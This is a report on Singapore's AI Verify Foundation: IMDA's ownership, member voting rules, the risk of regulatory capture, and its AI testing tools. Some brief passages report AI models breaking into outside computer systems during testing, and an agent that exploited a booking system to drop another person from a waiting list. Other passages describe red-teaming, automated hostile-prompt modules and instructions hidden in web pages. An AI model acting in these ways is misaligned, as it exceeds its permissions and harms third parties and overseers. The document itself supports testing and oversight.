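# Singapore's AI Verify Foundation and company membership in government AI testing

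## Why governments test AI together with companies

The AI Verify Foundation is a not-for-profit company in Singapore that develops open-source software and guidance for testing artificial intelligence. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which promotes and regulates Singapore's digital sector, set it up in June 2023 and owns all of it. Companies join the Foundation as members, and some get a vote on the committee that guides its strategy. In the United States and the United Kingdom, a public institute instead signs a separate agreement with each AI company whose unreleased models it wants to examine.

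Both arrangements respond to the difficulty governments have in testing AI on their own. Suppose a health ministry wants to know whether a hospital's chatbot is safe for patients. The company that trained the underlying model knows how it was trained and what safeguards it has. The hospital has the patients' questions, the documents the chatbot draws on, and doctors who can recognise a wrong answer. The ministry has none of this, and probably few staff who could use it. Testing is easier for regulators of older technologies. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, contrasts AI with cars, which the US road safety agency crashes into walls with dummies inside. The agency shares the data with the public and prescribes national standards. It can run these tests without the carmaker's help, but nobody outside an AI developer can do anything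 similar to a closed model before its release unless the developer gives them access.

### Testing a model and testing an application

Model testing examines a general-purpose system before anyone has adapted it to a particular job. It checks what the model can do, such as whether it can help someone break into a computer network, and how well its safeguards hold when a user tries to get round them. Application testing examines a finished product built on a model, such as the hospital chatbot, and checks whether the product gives its users correct answers.

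Test results for a model are a poor guide to how an application built on it will behave, and the reverse is also true. A model may score well on a medical benchmark (a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule) and still power a chatbot that recommends the wrong dose because the hospital loaded an outdated document. If that chatbot correctly answered a thousand questions about prescriptions and visiting hours, testers still wouldn't know whether the same model could help design a pathogen.

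Singapore does both kinds of testing, and IMDA's *Singapore announces new AI Safety initiatives at the global AI Action Summit* (2025) lists three examples. In one, a pilot, the Foundation and IMDA brought together firms that sell testing services and deployers, the organisations that put AI applications to use. The other two tested models. Singapore and partner institutes abroad checked whether models' safeguards hold up in ten languages, including Cantonese and Telugu, across five categories of harm. IMDA and the non-profit Humane Intelligence had also run a red-teaming challenge, in which people try to make AI systems misbehave to find their weaknesses. More than 350 people from nine countries used their own languages and English to try to draw cultural stereotypes out of four models.

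Roughly speaking, the Foundation works mainly on applications, while the American, British and Singaporean institutes work mainly on models. Tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, fall between the two, because an agent is a model plus whatever tools and permissions someone has given it. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us* describes one such test, a study with its Korean counterpart of how agents leak data during routine tasks.

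Whether a government is testing models or applications determines whom it has to approach. A handful of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, have what it needs to test models, but what it needs to test applications is spread across a great many deployers.

### Membership and bilateral agreements

A membership body admits every company in the same membership class under the same standing rules. The AI Verify Foundation's *About the Foundation* lists a "neutral platform" for sharing ideas on testing and governing AI as part of the Foundation's mission. The Foundation's software is open source, so companies can use it without joining. Because members work alongside their competitors, it is harder for any one company to get privileged access to the agency, and companies are unlikely to bring unreleased models to the Foundation.

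A bilateral agreement is between one government body and one company, usually through a voluntary memorandum of understanding. Two parties can more easily agree on how to handle secrets, including pre-release access, which lets a government test a model before the public can use it. The drawbacks are that terms may differ from company to company and outsiders learn only what the parties choose to publish. The parties can also change the terms. CDO Magazine (2026) reported that the agreements the US institute announced with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in 2026 built on earlier partnerships, which the parties had renegotiated to fit the directives of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the administration's AI Action Plan.

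These approaches differ largely because the governments want to test different things, more than because they hold rival national philosophies. Separate agreements suit a government testing the closely guarded models of a few developers, while a membership organisation suits one working with many deployers that have similar problems. Singapore started with a membership organisation and now also signs agreements with individual companies.

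### The institutions

IMDA is a statutory board, a government agency with its own legal identity. It has worked on AI governance since 2018, according to its *Responsible AI boosts consumer trust and business growth in Singapore*. IMDA and the country's data protection commission published the Model AI Governance Framework, which turns broad ethical principles into steps companies can take. In 2022 the two agencies launched AI Verify, a voluntary testing framework and software toolkit that combines technical tests with checks on a company's processes. The Foundation was set up a year later to support AI Verify's development and use. Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta, Microsoft, DBS Bank and Singapore Airlines are among the companies that have tried AI Verify and commented on it, and IMDA says publicly that it consistently feeds such comments back into the framework.

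On 22 May 2024, IMDA designated an existing research centre, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University (NTU), as the Singapore AI Safety Institute (NTU, *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute*, 2024). The centre does the technical work with IMDA as its partner, while IMDA sets the baseline policy and deals with foreign governments. The institute concentrates on agents and on how models behave across languages and cultures, and it also studies social effects such as emotional dependence on chatbots. A S$50 million grant from IMDA and the National Research Foundation, a government research funder, has funded the centre's work since October 2022. IMDA owns the AI Verify Foundation outright, and it oversees and partly funds the institute.

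Britain's counterpart, the AI Security Institute, describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, told a parliamentary committee by letter that the new name better reflected a focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud. A ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament (2025), a site that republishes parliamentary records, committed the institute to testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". The statement also kept the older concern that risks might come from the models themselves, as well as from people who misuse them. In July 2026 the government broke up the institute's parent department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office (UK Government, *Machinery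 of Government changes*).

The American body began as the US AI Safety Institute and has been renamed twice. Carvao (2025) dates the announcement of its second name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to 3 June 2025, and saw in it a shift of emphasis from safety to "secure innovation". By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general. The center belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its remit is to be the industry's main point of contact in government for testing. It signs voluntary agreements with developers and evaluates capabilities that could threaten national security,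 above all in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign systems, some of which it can test without anyone's permission. In 2026 it examined GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose developer, Z.ai, had published the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for anyone to download.

At the end of 2026, CAISSI is small and unsettled. ABC News put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. In November, ABC also reported that CAISSI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by the news site The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House.

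In all three countries, the government bodies that test AI also promote it or work alongside people who do. IMDA's task is to build up the digital economy. The British institute is now housed with a new AI taskforce. The UK Government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* lists unlocking growth and spreading AI through the public sector among the taskforce's purposes. CAISI's own remit includes guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. Singapore is not unusual in combining the two jobs, though it is more open about it than most.

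### What counts as capture

Such closeness invites the charge of capture, meaning that a public body's decisions are steered toward the interests of the industry it deals with and away from the public's. The idea is usually traced to the Chicago economist George Stigler, although Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article that made it famous. In that article, *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler argued that industries generally acquire regulation and that it then works mainly for their benefit. In his account, companies lack the state's power to coerce, so they try to use it to obtain subsidies, barriers against new rivals, measures that weaken substitute products, and price controls. One of his examples was the limits that American states set on trucks in the early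 1930s, when trucks were taking business from the railways. Texas and Louisiana capped the load at 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, wanted a stricter definition of capture because most people who allege it never try to establish causation. Under their definition (quoted in full in The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*), regulation must turn away from the public interest and toward the regulated industry "consistently or repeatedly", and this must happen "by the intent and action of the industry itself". A single bad decision or a regulator's own incompetence does not qualify.

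In the kind of capture Stigler had in mind, a company gains something worth money, and officials or politicians gain support, funds or future jobs. A voluntary testing body has little coercive power to use on a company's behalf, so its members stand to gain less than they would from a truck quota. They might gain a test that their own products pass easily, a form of official endorsement, or a reason for legislators to put off binding rules.

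Even officials who want only what is good for the public may go wrong if most of what they know comes from the companies. In GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives*, Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, says that the private sector "knows a lot more" than government about AI applications. She was talking about which uses the market would welcome, but companies also know more about hazards. In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic each reported that their models had got into outside computer systems during testing or after gaining unintended internet access. In Lee's account of these incidents, *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust* (2026), the news came in every case from the company concerned.

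Officials may also come to share the industry's outlook, which writers on regulation often call cultural capture. People who attend the same workshops and build the same tools start to agree on which problems are serious. This can happen without any company planning it, so it fits badly with Carpenter and Moss's requirement of intent, as do many cases where officials depend on companies for information. The public may lose just as much whether or not the influence is intended, which is a good reason to use the broader sense of "capture" for bodies like the Foundation.

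Cooperation alone is not evidence of capture, because competent testing requires much of the same contact. Even in Stigler's own data, industry pressure and a public purpose shaped the same rule. He tried to explain the states' truck weight limits by the railways' exposure to competition, the number of trucks on farms, and the quality of the roads, which stood in for the public's worry about road damage. All three had a statistically significant effect on the limits for four-wheel trucks. Moss and Carpenter, in the conclusion to their volume, likewise call capture "neither absolute nor uni-dimensional". A convincing case for capture needs evidence that the companies changed a decision, for example by getting the body to drop a test or withhold a finding, and some sign that the public was worse off for it.

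Even then, someone has to say what the public interest was. Carpenter concedes in ProMarket, an economics publication, that there are no agreed measures or warning signs for capture. He suggests one workable standard, which is the purposes a legislature has written into statute. Singapore's statutes mostly don't set out such purposes for AI testing.

### Singapore's voluntary approach

Singapore has no general AI law. In October 2025 the Ministry of Digital Development and Information told Parliament that broad statutes such as the Personal Data Protection Act and the Broadcasting Act already cover many of the risks. There are also sectoral guidelines for healthcare, finance and law, and narrow acts against specific harms such as manipulated election content. IMDA's frameworks are additional guidance. In its reply on baseline disclosures, for example, the ministry describes IMDA's transparency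 guidelines for chatbots as a "voluntary baseline".

Members of Parliament repeatedly asked in 2026 when the voluntary stage would end. In February, one cited the blocking of xAI's chatbot Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia and asked whether IMDA would mandate content filters and watermarks, and how the ministry would audit models against its own framework. MDDI began its February 2026 reply by saying that testing standards were still developing. In May, Sylvia Lim asked what would turn the new framework for AI agents into enforceable standards in high-risk sectors. In its May 2026 reply, MDDI named no trigger and promised to keep monitoring and adjusting. In July, another member asked for the thresholds behind the updated national AI strategy's statement that the government would "regulate or legislate where necessary and effective". MDDI said in its July 2026 reply that this depends on how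 an organisation deploys the technology, what harm could follow, and whether existing measures deal with it.

The government's tone changed somewhat in the autumn. Teo wrote in September, as Lee reported, that AI would eventually need arrangements like those of civil aviation, which has thousands of standards and regulations. In October, CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026) reported her saying that the government was looking at tighter protection as systems grow more autonomous. A month later, AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026) reported that her colleague Jasmin Lau had told Parliament that Singapore was developing safeguards and standards for agents with industry, regulators and international partners. These are statements of intent, and none announces a general law. The approach was still voluntary in November 2026, but it was less certain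 how long that would last.

In its July reply, the ministry also said that sectoral guidelines may not be "for compliance at the outset", but that they give agencies useful feedback for future policy. If IMDA's testing guidance also informs later policy, companies that help write a voluntary test today may be drafting part of a future binding rule.

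## Who owns the Foundation and who votes in it

The Foundation's rules partly determine how far companies can steer those voluntary tests. Companies have eight of the nine votes on its governing committee. IMDA has the ninth and is the Foundation's sole owner.

Josephine Teo, then minister for communications and information, announced the Foundation on 7 June 2023 at a technology conference in Singapore. IMDA opened AI Verify's code to the public at the same time. According to AAP's *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation* (2023), a copy of IMDA's press release, the agency thought the technology for testing AI was still immature and wanted to "crowd in the best expertise" from industry and research. Teo thought the government could not do it alone.

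### The premier members

The Foundation has two classes of member. Each premier member has a vote on the governing committee, and general members have none. The seven original premier members were IMDA itself, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Salesforce, the open-source software company Red Hat, and Aicadium, the AI centre of Singapore's state investment company, Temasek. More than 60 others joined as general members, including Meta, DBS Bank, Singapore Airlines and the Chinese AI company SenseTime.

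The AI Verify Foundation had nine premier members by late November 2026. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* lists Amazon Web Services (AWS), Dell, Google, IBM, IMDA, Microsoft, Red Hat, Resaro and Salesforce. The same page still listed the original seven in December 2024, so the change probably came in 2025 or 2026.

AWS and Dell had dealt with AI Verify long before they had votes. IMDA consulted AWS when it first developed the framework, and Dell was one of the companies that took an interest in the 2022 pilot. The third newcomer, Resaro, is in the business of testing other organisations' AI, and the Foundation has accredited it as a tester. In a statement printed by TechNode Global about a partnership with the technology company Temus, Resaro's co-chief executive, April Chin, described it as a premier member and "an independent AI assurance provider". Aicadium has moved from premier to general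 membership. Its 2023 statement of support now appears among those of the general members, almost unchanged except that the word "premier" has been removed.

These moves cut IMDA's share of the votes from one in seven to one in nine. Seven of the nine votes now belong to American companies that sell software, computing equipment or cloud services. None of the nine voting members is mainly a deployer, which is odd for a body that works mostly on deployers' applications. The suppliers also use AI themselves, and the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify users* features Dell and IBM. But the banks, hospitals and airlines that have joined are all general members.

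### The charter

Under the AI Verify Foundation's membership charter, each premier member appoints one representative to the governing committee, and these representatives elect a chair. The chair may appoint further representatives, who can attend and speak but cannot vote. Observers, invited guests and the Foundation's staff cannot vote either.

The charter does not reserve the chair for IMDA or require the chair to be one of the voting representatives. The chair's power to appoint people to non-voting seats may matter more than it seems, because a chair could use it to bring in a patients' group or a university, or to fill the seats with like-minded colleagues. One general member described itself as "honoured to be a part of the AI Verify Foundation Committee", which could refer to one of these non-voting seats or just be loose wording.

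The committee's stated goal is to work by consensus. If it needs a vote, each premier member's representative has one, and the following rules apply:

- **Quorum:** two-thirds of all the premier members' representatives must be present. Without them the committee can go on talking but cannot decide anything.
- **Decisions:** a majority is enough at a meeting with a quorum, and the chair has a casting vote if the result is a tie.
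- **Amendments:** changing the charter takes two-thirds of all the premier members' representatives, whether or not they attend.

Proceedings are confidential unless the committee waives confidentiality. It may hold open meetings for the wider community, but only if it chooses to.

Each company also signs its own membership agreement, which sets out its benefits and duties. Outsiders cannot read these agreements, but the charter prevails where the two conflict, so a company could not have privately negotiated a second vote. It could still have obtained favourable terms on anything the charter leaves out, such as an early look at new tools.

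The intellectual property rules also limit what a member can get for itself. Contributors give their code under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell it, and the Foundation publishes its own code on the same terms. In IMDA's *What the Premier Members of AI Verify Foundation have to say*, a set of launch statements, Salesforce's Kathy Baxter predicted that open source would "create a level playing field for all". Members still own whatever they build on top of the code.

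Under the AI Verify Foundation's charter, the governing committee will form a technical committee "at an appropriate time" and decide who sits on it and what it does. That provision was in the charter in August 2025 and was still there a year later, but nothing public shows that the technical committee exists. Many open-source projects have such a committee so that engineers, rather than sponsors, decide which code to accept. Without one, the Foundation's staff presumably decide, and their only formal guidance comes from the premier members.

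### Counting the votes

With nine voters, six make a quorum. If exactly six attend, four of them can carry a decision. If the six split evenly, the chair decides. Three of the nine organisations could therefore decide a matter if the chair is one of them.

Electronic votes are stricter, since they need a majority of "all Governing Committee representatives". That means five votes if the phrase covers only the nine voters. But the charter also uses the word "representatives" for the chair's non-voting appointees. With four appointees there would be thirteen representatives, and on a literal reading a proposal would need seven of the nine votes.

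The same rules give these thresholds for the original committee and the present one, leaving aside casting votes and counting only voters in electronic ballots:

| | Seven voters (2023) | Nine voters (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Quorum | 5 | 6 |
| Votes needed when a bare quorum attends | 3 | 4 |
| Votes needed in an electronic ballot | 4 | 5 |
| Votes needed to amend the charter | 5 | 6 |
| Votes that companies have | 6 | 8 |

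Any six of the eight companies could meet, take a decision or rewrite the charter while IMDA's representative was absent or voting against. Five of the original six companies could have done the same under these rules, so the larger membership didn't create this possibility. The charter gives IMDA no veto, and it would need three companies on its side to block an amendment.

IBM bought Red Hat in 2019, but the charter has no rule that merges the votes of related companies, so the group has two votes. That is half the number needed at a thinly attended meeting. The seven American suppliers together have one more vote than an amendment requires.

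Google, Microsoft and AWS compete fiercely for the same cloud customers, and each would notice a test that favoured another's products, so it would be wrong to assume they act as a bloc. They probably all want tests that are cheap to run and don't embarrass suppliers in general. No voting record is public, and a committee that aims for consensus may rarely vote.

### What IMDA's ownership does to the votes

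The companies have less power than one would expect from counting their votes, because they are not legally members of the Foundation. Under the charter's footnote, premier and general members are not "constitutional members" and have none of the rights that Singapore's Companies Act 1967 gives to a member of a company limited by guarantee.

A company limited by guarantee has no shares. Instead of shareholders, it has legal members, who promise to pay a fixed sum towards its debts if it closes. These members can ordinarily vote at general meetings, change the company's constitution and remove its directors. IMDA is the Foundation's sole owner, so presumably only IMDA has these rights. Google and the others have only the rights set out in their contract with the Foundation and in the charter.

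Six companies could therefore rewrite the charter, but not the constitution, which takes precedence over it. The charter also gives the committee no power over the Foundation's budget, its directors, or the hiring and dismissal of its executive director. *Shameek Kundu*, a profile on the OECD's AI policy site, lists Kundu as executive director and as a government stakeholder. He had earlier helped build an AI testing business at the start-up TruEra, and until 2020 he was group chief data officer at Standard Chartered, a bank that is now a general member. A testing body needs people with this kind of experience, but hiring them is also a common way for a public body to take on the industry's outlook.

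Most of the committee's powers are advisory. It provides "guidance" on the Foundation's strategy and membership, promotes the Foundation, and votes on related matters that come before it. Its role in the product roadmap, the plan for which tools to build next, is less clear. Its task there is "providing guidance on the development and setting the direction" of the roadmap, which could mean that it advises on both, or that it advises on development and sets the direction itself.

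*Ensuring the Responsible Use of AI* (2023), a client note from the Singapore law firm Rajah & Tann, describes the premier members as setting AI Verify's strategic directions and roadmap. IMDA's own release used the weaker word "guide". The charter supports IMDA's wording on strategy but doesn't settle which description is right about the roadmap, so the companies' formal influence is probably greatest over the choice of tools.

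IMDA can probably also decide who gets a vote. Companies join by signing an agreement with the Foundation, and the committee only gives guidance on membership. The charter has no entry criteria for the premier class and no limit on its size. If IMDA feared that suppliers would outvote it, it could have the Foundation, its subsidiary, admit a hospital group, a university and a consumer association.

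Suppose the eight companies voted to drop a planned benchmark because their products did badly on it. IMDA could tell the Foundation to build the benchmark anyway, and nothing in the charter clearly obliges the Foundation to follow the committee's guidance. But the companies supply code, test cases and staff time, and their names help persuade other companies to use the tools. If IMDA overruled them, any of them could stop contributing. Ownership protects IMDA from being outvoted, but it does much less to reduce IMDA's need for the companies' help, which would give them influence even if they had no votes.

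IMDA's own board also has ties to business. Its chairman, Russell Tham, was also Temasek's head of emerging technologies, according to IMDA's 2024/25 annual report, *Architecting Singapore's Digital Future*. He held both posts while Temasek's Aicadium had a vote at the Foundation. The board that IMDA listed a year earlier also included a senior partner at the consultancy Kearney. Statutory boards in Singapore commonly recruit directors from business, and these appointments don't suggest anything improper, but they do mean that IMDA's ownership of the Foundation doesn't amount to control by career officials alone.

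### The general members

The general membership is far larger and more varied than the premier class. The AI Verify Foundation's *What Our General Members Say* contained well over 250 statements in December 2026. General members include OpenAI, Meta and Cohere, as well as the Chinese developers Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and Kimi. Singapore's three big banks, DBS, OCBC and UOB, have also joined, as have Standard Chartered, UBS and JPMorganChase.

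A large group of members sells inspection, auditing or monitoring services and tools. It includes long-established inspection companies such as TÜV SÜD, SGS and Bureau Veritas, the accounting firms EY, KPMG and PwC (the Foundation has also accredited PwC as a tester), and dozens of start-ups that sell tools for monitoring AI agents. Other members include trade associations such as the Asia Internet Coalition and the Business Software Alliance, and consultancies that advise companies on dealing with governments, such as BowerGroupAsia, Flint Global and Access Partnership.

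Two members, the research non-profit FAR.AI and the China-based Concordia AI, work specifically on the safety of advanced AI. Members also include public bodies, such as the government's technology agency (GovTech) and Changi General Hospital. The operator of Singapore's zoo is also a member.

The list is still growing, and between July and December 2026 the AI Verify Foundation added statements from Cohere, Kimi, LinkedIn, the inspection company Intertek and the mining company BHP. LinkedIn belongs to Microsoft, so Microsoft has a vote through its own premier membership and a subsidiary in the general class.

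Anthropic had no statement in either month. This is good evidence, but not proof, that it hasn't joined, because a member might not have supplied a statement. Anthropic has still taken part in Singapore's testing work. IMDA's undated *List of Participants in Sandbox* names it alongside AWS, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia. So among the best-known frontier developers, Google has a vote, OpenAI is a general member, and Anthropic has worked with IMDA apparently without being a member. Members can also have private arrangements with Singapore, as Microsoft does through a separate memorandum.

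### What members want from joining

Most of the statements companies wrote for the Foundation's website are publicity. In nearly all of them, the company says it believes in responsible AI. The more useful ones mention something the company expects to gain.

BGA is the most frank about wanting influence. It sees the Foundation as a chance for companies to influence how government and industry together develop AI, its testing and its regulation. BGA describes its own work as promoting constructive engagement between regulators, its partners and business, which is close to selling influence over regulation. Other companies use milder language. DBS hopes to "help shape the emerging initiatives in this space", and the supermarket operator FairPrice Group wants frameworks that "regulate the technology appropriately and proportionately". The hiring-software company retrain.ai cites its part in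 shaping New York City's Law 144, which regulates automated hiring tools, as evidence of its commitment to responsible AI.

These statements are evidence that some members want to influence rules, but not that this has harmed the public, so they don't meet Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture. The proportionate rules that a supermarket chain asks for may be good rules. BGA's remark matters mainly because BGA treats the Foundation as a place where companies can influence regulation, but the charter limits the Foundation to tools, standards and best practices.

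Many members want to use AI Verify to help sell their own products and services. Amdocs, which supplies software to telecoms companies and banks, planned to add the AI Verify toolkit to its services. IBM announced at the launch that its AI governance platform supported the framework. Tictag, which prepares data for training AI, expected to rely on AI Verify's reputation as it expanded abroad, and JJ Innovation Enterprise hoped that membership would "enhance our solution credibility". Protum offers certification services that it says make AI Verify's principles "commercially actionable".

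Companies like these benefit more from a respected test than a discredited one, so they have a reason to keep standards up. Testing firms, unlike AI developers, would also earn more if testing became compulsory, expensive and frequent. If there is a danger of capture by testing firms, it is that there would be too much testing of a kind that is easy to sell.

Some members have interests directly opposed to those of the model developers. Music Rights (Singapore), which collects royalties for producers, wants AI companies to get full authorisation and licences before using copyrighted works. IFPI, the recording industry's international body, also made a statement about copyright when it joined. Concordia AI wants outside testers involved throughout an AI system's life. Vigil, a start-up that builds tamper-evident records of what AI systems do, argues that AI providers "cannot credibly audit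 and defend their own systems".

So the Foundation doesn't represent a single industry interest, and a proposal that suited one group of members would often annoy another. But most of this disagreement is among members without votes. The premier class has no bank, rights-holder or safety group, and apart from IMDA, its only member that isn't a large technology supplier is Resaro.

The premier members' own statements from 2023 are blander, but the choice of signatories suggests that several companies saw the Foundation partly as a matter of government relations or sales. Google's head of government affairs for the region signed its statement, and a vice president for business development signed Aicadium's. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, signed for his company. Only Salesforce's signatory had a job title in AI ethics. These people did not necessarily sit on the committee.

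### What is not public

Anyone can read the charter, see who the premier members are and download the code. That is more than outsiders usually learn about the terms on which a company works with a government. Several other things are missing from the Foundation's website and do not seem to be public anywhere else:

- the current number of members, for which the only official figure is the "more than 60" general members of June 2023
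- the fees for either class of membership, if there are any
- the membership agreements
- the committee's minutes and any record of its votes

The website has no accounts for the Foundation either. IMDA's group accounts may include its subsidiary's finances, but consolidated figures might not show how much of the Foundation's money comes from IMDA and how much from companies. IMDA and the Foundation have been working towards using public money to pay part of what deployers in their testing sandbox spend on testers, some of which are members.

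The missing fee information matters because money could undo what the footnote achieves. If premier members paid for most of the Foundation's budget, IMDA would find it hard to ignore their guidance, whatever their legal status. If membership is free, the companies have less leverage, and IMDA has in effect given them their votes. Publishing the figures would not be unusual. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), an industry project under the Linux Foundation, advertises gold membership at $200,000 and silver at $10,000, along with what each buys. Its platinum members get full voting rights on important governance and policy decisions.

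The minutes matter even more for judging capture, because the committee's records are the most likely place to find out whether premier members ever persuaded the Foundation to drop a test or adopt a better one. The committee can release them without amending the charter, since it can waive confidentiality by an ordinary majority, which is four votes at a meeting of six.

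## The testing tools members help to build

Premier members help guide the product roadmap of the Foundation, which has two main testing tools. The AI Verify toolkit tests conventional AI, such as a model that scores loan applications. Project Moonshot tests applications built on large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind chatbots. IMDA has also published two Starter Kits, which are voluntary guides to testing LLM applications and AI agents.

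### The AI Verify framework and toolkit

The AI Verify testing framework is a checklist with eleven principles. The AI Verify Foundation lists them as transparency, explainability, repeatability, safety, security, robustness, fairness, data governance, accountability, human oversight, and a broad principle covering inclusive growth and the well-being of society and the environment. Each principle has its own criteria, and a company uses documents to show that it meets them. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) gives an example of such a process check: "carry out regular tests to evaluate for safety and possible harms". A bank might answer with its test plan and a year of dated reports. An assessor could use these to confirm that the tests took place, but complete paperwork would not guarantee that the bank's model is good.

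The toolkit's technical tests cover only fairness, explainability and robustness. A tester needs the model's inputs and outputs but not its inner workings. Explainability tests estimate how much each input, such as income or age, contributed to a decision. Robustness tests alter the inputs slightly, for example by blurring a photograph, and check whether the answers change. Fairness tests compare the model's results for different groups of people.

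Suppose a bank tries its lending model on 200 past borrowers, 100 from each of two groups, and already knows who repaid:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers who repaid | 80 | 60 |
| Of these, the model approves | 56 | 42 |
| Borrowers who defaulted | 20 | 40 |
| Of these, the model approves | 4 | 3 |
| All approvals | 60 | 45 |

The model approves 60% of group A and 45% of group B, so it fails a test that requires equal overall approval rates. It approves 70% of the people who would repay in each group (56 of 80 and 42 of 60), so it passes a test that requires equal approval rates for good borrowers. It approves 20% of the people who would default in group A and 7.5% in group B, so it fails a test that requires equal approval rates for bad borrowers. Because the two groups repay at different rates, a model could pass all three tests only if it approved good and bad borrowers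 at the same rate.

Whoever picks the measure can therefore decide the result. IMDA accepts that the definition of fairness varies with each use of AI and depends on what the organisation wants to prioritise. Banks get more direction than most organisations. In April 2025 the Foundation added the tools from Veritas, a financial-sector initiative, to help banks meet the central bank's testing requirements.

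### Project Moonshot

The Foundation launched Moonshot in May 2024 as a trial version that combined benchmarks and red-teaming. A benchmark test in Moonshot is called a recipe. It contains a set of prompts, the correct answers where there are any, and a way of scoring the replies. In one sample question from the AI Verify Foundation, the application has to say whether nasi lemak is an Indian dish of coconut rice with braised chicken. (It is a Malay dish.)

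Open-ended replies are harder to score, so another language model often scores them. Moonshot uses Meta's Llama Guard 2 for a safety benchmark from MLCommons, an AI benchmarking consortium. IMDA found that Llama Guard 2 missed fewer unacceptable replies than the alternatives it considered. A Meta model may therefore score an application built on Meta's own Llama, although users can switch to a different scoring model.

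A recipe can also turn the score into a grade from A to E. The AI Verify Foundation's *aiverify-moonshot*, the download page for an earlier release, has a sample recipe for toxic language that gives an A for scores from 0 to 19 and an E for scores of 80 or more. If the score is the percentage of toxic replies, an application that produced toxic text for 19 of every 100 prompts would get an A. The prompts are meant to provoke, so a few failures are likely, but a customer who saw only the grade would probably not guess there were that many. Moonshot also saves each prompt and reply, so readers can check the results themselves.

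A tester can red-team several applications at once by sending them all the same hostile prompt. Attack modules, small programs based on published research, automatically generate more hostile prompts. A newer version from IMDA fits into the systems that software teams use to check and release code, so the tests can run every time a team changes its application.

### The first Starter Kit

Moonshot is useful only if the tester knows what to look for. IMDA's first Starter Kit, published in January 2026, deals with five risks:

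- **Hallucination and inaccuracy:** the application gets facts wrong or makes them up, for example about a company's refund policy.
- **Bias in decision-making:** its recommendations are unfair to some groups. A tester might change only the sex on a CV and see whether the recommendation changes.
- **Undesirable content:** it produces hateful, illegal or otherwise harmful text. Testers also check whether it has become so cautious that it refuses harmless requests.
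- **Data leakage:** it reveals sensitive information, such as customer records.
- **Vulnerability to adversarial prompts:** someone can override its safeguards, either by typing instructions or by hiding them in a web page that the application reads.

IMDA tells testers to start with the whole application and then look at its parts. For example, a chatbot may give the right answer even though its search function fetched an irrelevant document, and testing only the answer would miss this fault.

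The company sets its own pass mark, because a medical tool needs to be more accurate than a general enquiry service. IMDA warns companies against quietly changing the mark afterwards to get a pass. It also says that an application with 99% accuracy could still be dangerous if the remaining 1% of its answers are bad enough.

IMDA recommends ten "core benchmarks" for common situations, but six were unfinished when the kit came out. IMDA was still developing five, on facts, law and undesirable content in Singapore and South-East Asia, and MLCommons was developing the sixth. Of the four available, only two were in Moonshot: the MLCommons safety benchmark and Meta's test for prompt attacks. Microsoft and the security company Lakera made the other two.

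The AI Verify Foundation says Moonshot's core benchmarks cover all five risks, but IMDA's list has no benchmarks for bias or data leakage, because IMDA considers both too dependent on the particular application. A company that runs only the ready-made tests will therefore miss those two risks.

### How much a score can tell

Suppose a chatbot gives unacceptable replies to 25 of 500 prompts. Its measured failure rate is 5%, but another 500 prompts of the same kind would probably give a slightly different figure. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. The standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 500), or about 0.01, and the interval extends roughly two standard errors on either side of the measured rate, from about 3% to 7%. If the company's limit were 6%, the chatbot would pass based on its measured rate, but its true failure rate could easily be above the limit.

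Smaller tests give much less certain results. By the same formula, 5 failures in 100 prompts give an interval of about 1% to 9%. IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one, so many tests that follow its advice will have intervals this wide or wider.

IMDA recommends calculating confidence intervals over repeated runs of a test. Repeated runs show how much an application's answers vary when it gets the same prompts again, but not whether those prompts resemble what real users will ask. If they don't, a narrow interval gives little assurance about how the application will perform with real users.

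Rare failures are harder to detect than IMDA estimates. IMDA says that detecting a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence would take roughly 10,000 prompts. But if each prompt has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a failure, a test of that size has only a 63% chance of finding any. Reaching 99.99% would take about 92,000 prompts. The larger number strengthens IMDA's argument that testers can't find rare failures by brute force and should also use red-teaming.

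### Testing what agents do

IMDA released its second Starter Kit, for AI agents, on 14 October 2026. It has four steps, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026): identify the risks, design tests, analyse the results and the logs of what the agent did, and then keep monitoring and retesting.

The logs matter because an agent can get the right result in the wrong way. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026) describes an agent in Australia that was asked to book a gym class for its user. The agent found a weakness in the booking system and removed someone else from the waiting list. A tester who checked only whether the user had a booking could have missed this. A tester using the kit would also check which tools the agent used, what information it opened, what it decided along the way, and whether it stayed within its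 permissions.

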